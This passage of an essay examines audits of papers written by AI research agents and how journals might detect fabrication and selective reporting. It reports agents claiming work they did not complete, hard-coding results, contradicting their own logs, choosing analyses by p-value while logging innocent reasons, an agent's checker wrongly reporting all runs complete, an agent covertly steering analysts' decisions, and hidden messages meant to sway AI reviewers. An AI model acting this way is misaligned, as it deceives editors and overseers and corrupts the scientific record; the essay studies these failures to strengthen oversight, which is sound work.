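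Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any paper generated by an AI scientist system, and actively audit this material. They also want developers to make their systems record every step and to release the records. According to NDTV, Shah's team wants logs to show what the system tried, what failed and what it reported. If journals applied the requirement only to papers written entirely by AI, they would miss many ordinary uses of agents. A social scientist who has an agent run the regressions and then writes the paper alone has the same selection problem.

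### An audit of 135 agent-written papers

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, applied a similar audit to nine newer agents. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Each agent attempted all 15 and submitted a paper with its code and execution logs. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission against a list of requirements.

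Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one integrity requirement. The 21 that passed every requirement came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). The all-or-nothing rule explains little of the failure rate. Allowing a submission to miss up to a tenth of the requirements would let only ten more pass, all from the same three agents.

The next table lists the defects the judge found. A submission can have several.

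| Defect | Submissions | Where a reviewer would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code | 90 | Code |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Logs |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Logs and code |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Logs and code |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Partly visible in the paper |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Logs or the original study |
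| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Code |

Most of these defects concern fabrication or carelessness, and none of the categories is specifically selective reporting. The closest are misleading comparisons and the use of held-out data, which lets test results influence the choice of method. The counts for each agent imply that between 28 and 44 submissions, a quarter to two-fifths of those that failed, had at least one of these two defects. This range is a rough guide to selection, because a comparison can mislead through careless wording, and an agent can search widely without breaking any listed requirement.

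The judge always had the paper, code and logs together, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many defects a reviewer with only the manuscript would have missed. But the two most common defects are disagreements between the paper and its code or recorded results, which no reviewer can find by reading the paper alone.

The agents' records were also inadequate in 128 submissions, although the instructions had told the agents to provide them. The required files included a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each random seed and a record of attempted work, which a reviewer needs to detect selection. A journal that only asks for logs may therefore receive incomplete ones, so it would be safer to have the software around the agent write them.

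An agent's own check of its records can fail too. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then built a checker from the program's list of runs. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. An auditor that relies on the agent's list would make the same mistake, so it has to check the runs against the plan.

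The count of 114 depends heavily on the automated judge. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of scientists who read papers by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a paper had achieved its goal. It also agreed with about 80% of the major weaknesses they raised, counting only those the requirements covered. However, nobody asked the scientists to trace numbers back to the logs, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the integrity verdicts are accurate. Astra also judged its own papers, which received the best verdicts. The judge had to justify each verdict in writing and cite evidence, so a person can check a disputed verdict without repeating the audit (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026).

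Repeated audits of the same submission don't always give the same verdict. In a sample of 52 submissions, Astra gave the same overall integrity verdict in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark reduced this variation by requiring the same answer in at least three of four runs. At a journal, an author who can run the auditor privately could revise or resubmit a borderline paper until it passes.

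Automated audits are at least quick. Grading all 135 submissions took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each, while the agents took more than 14 hours on average to produce each one.

A review of the records can also clear an agent of selective reporting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Of 11 people who had predicted the agents' behaviour, 7 had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Two papers are too few to show how common selective reporting is, but the finished papers alone could not have shown whether the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

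### Why a defensible specification passes

An automated auditor works best on questions it can answer from the files. It can rerun the script to see whether it produces the number in the paper, compare the regression formula with the methods section, check whether test data entered the training set, and look for planned analyses that were never run. But the files do not show whether the agent would have chosen the same regression if the p-value had been 0.30.

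Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 review the replayed analyses from the New Jersey minimum-wage task, and the reviewers judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. Yet the agents chose each of the four main employment measures, and each way of treating restaurant chains, 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result.

The reviewers may have been right, because each of these options is defensible. The bias comes from the agent switching between them according to the p-value. A reviewer who sees one analysis at a time can't detect this, because detecting it requires comparing the agent's choices across many samples.

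A run log can help reviewers detect selective reporting if it shows, for example, that the agent tried four measures before picking one. But the agent usually records a good reason for its choice, and an auditor that accepts the reason will pass the result. When the agent Luna analysed attitudes to immigration, it wrote in its log that comparing outcomes would not determine which one it chose, then led with the outcome that had the clearest negative estimate.

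The auditor could instead ignore the stated reasons and flag every specification that the agent chose after seeing the alternatives' results. This rule would flag nearly every agent that explores. It would also flag Sonnet's minimum-wage result, even though the replays showed no sign of selection. An auditor with only one log therefore has to choose between missing selection and raising many false alarms. Replays are the more direct way to distinguish selection from ordinary exploration.

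Auditors can't rely on learning the typical signs of a biased analysis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to select results that supported the hypothesis, the two agents changed different decisions. The correlation between their changes across decisions was −0.06, so knowing one agent's pattern would not have helped an auditor examine the other.

Comparing a plan with a conclusion is easier, provided the records have a fixed format. Every run in that experiment saved its plan and conclusion as separate files. Alizadeh and colleagues searched all 240 files for wording that stated a decision rule, and audited the classification by hand. They found that Claude Code had sometimes planned a rule and then left it out of the conclusion, which someone who read only the conclusion would not notice.

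Automated auditors can also be manipulated. Luo and colleagues cite a report that human researchers have hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, along with evidence that this works. They warn that an automated scientist could do something similar. Giving an auditor logs to read may increase this risk, because the agent under review may have written much of the added text.

### Can the analyst in charge notice?

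The person who works with the agent seems better placed than an outside reviewer to detect selective reporting, because they see the choices as they happen. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested whether people who work with an agent keep their independent judgement. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, they recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, 50 of whom used Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8. The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative whether to expand or end an advisory programme for its members.

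Along the way, they made four choices, each between two reasonable options. One choice, according to the Russian outlet The Insider, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour and didn't tell the analyst. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence went against it.

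The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions. Because that option was assigned at random, they would have chosen it about half the time without any influence, so the agent must have reversed at least 72% of the choices that would otherwise have gone the other way. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed.

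Many analysts did not seem to notice the agent's influence. When they explained their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. Just over half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest.

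This fits older evidence on expert judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as undergraduates, but the students admitted this, while the agents largely insisted they had relied on the property's features.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. With about 25 analysts per group, the gap could easily be chance. The researchers explain that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold the programme had to meet. The threshold resembles a decision rule fixed in advance, and may have limited the agent's influence.

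Analysts with an agent also took less time, a median of 65 minutes compared with 90 for those without one. Of the 50 with an agent, 3 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 without. But those 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain either difference. The 86% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from random assignment among the 50 who used an agent. However, the study covered only one task and one model, and the researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, so its influence in ordinary work may be weaker.

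The agent's preferences in this experiment were arbitrary, whereas the agents' preferences in the employment trial depended partly on p-values. If analysts adopt preferences of that kind as readily, a selected specification can reach a journal under a human author's name, with reasons the author sincerely believes are their own. Asking the author whether anyone searched for the result would then reveal little. This would also weaken developers' reply that a human should oversee every stage, since an overseer who approves each choice may add no independent check.

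The researchers suggest that agents ask for the analyst's opinion before making a recommendation and present the arguments for both options. They also suggest that organisations decide which choices people must make themselves. Asking first may not be enough, because analysts who had already stated a preference still gave it up in 60% of disagreements. This safeguard would be stronger if the software recorded the analyst's choice before the agent argued against it and logged any later change.

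### What an editor can infer from a significant result

If reviewers can't see the specification search, an editor has to judge a significant result by how often such results are true. Suppose authors study 1,000 possible effects, of which 200 are real, and submit only significant findings.

| How the authors work | True findings submitted | False findings submitted | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
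| One planned test each, with 80% power | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Search as Luna did in the employment trial | 200 | 784 | 20% |
| Half plan, half search | 180 | 412 | 30% |

The second row assumes that search finds every real effect and gives a false positive 98% of the time when there is none. A significant finding is then barely more likely to be true than an effect picked at random before the study. Luna's rate came from a prompt that asked for a compelling finding, so other uses of agents may produce fewer false positives. In the third row, careful authors' findings are still true 80% of the time, but an editor who can't tell them from the rest can give any submitted finding only a 30% chance of being true.

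The effort of searching for a significant result used to provide some protection against selective reporting. In the model in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026), researchers know that journals prefer significant results and sometimes results with a particular sign. They can push an estimate over the threshold through small changes, but this takes effort, and how much depends on how far they move the estimate and on its standard error. If it takes enough effort, a researcher whose result is far from significant will give up, so a significant result still carries some information.

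Agents weaken this protection by doing the searching themselves. An editor also cannot rely on a very low p-value, because a fast search often produces one even when there is no real effect.

Authors have little individual reason to limit their use of AI. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, respondents were more optimistic about AI helping them write publishable papers than about its effect on the social sciences as a whole.

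Requiring logs would help an editor identify careful authors, but a clean log does not prove that an author ran only one planned test, because the author may have tried other specifications privately first.

An editor who has the data can also run agents on the paper's question. Twenty fresh runs would cost about $34 at the price per run that Miao and colleagues reported. If only one reached the published conclusion, the editor would have good reason to ask how the authors arrived at it.
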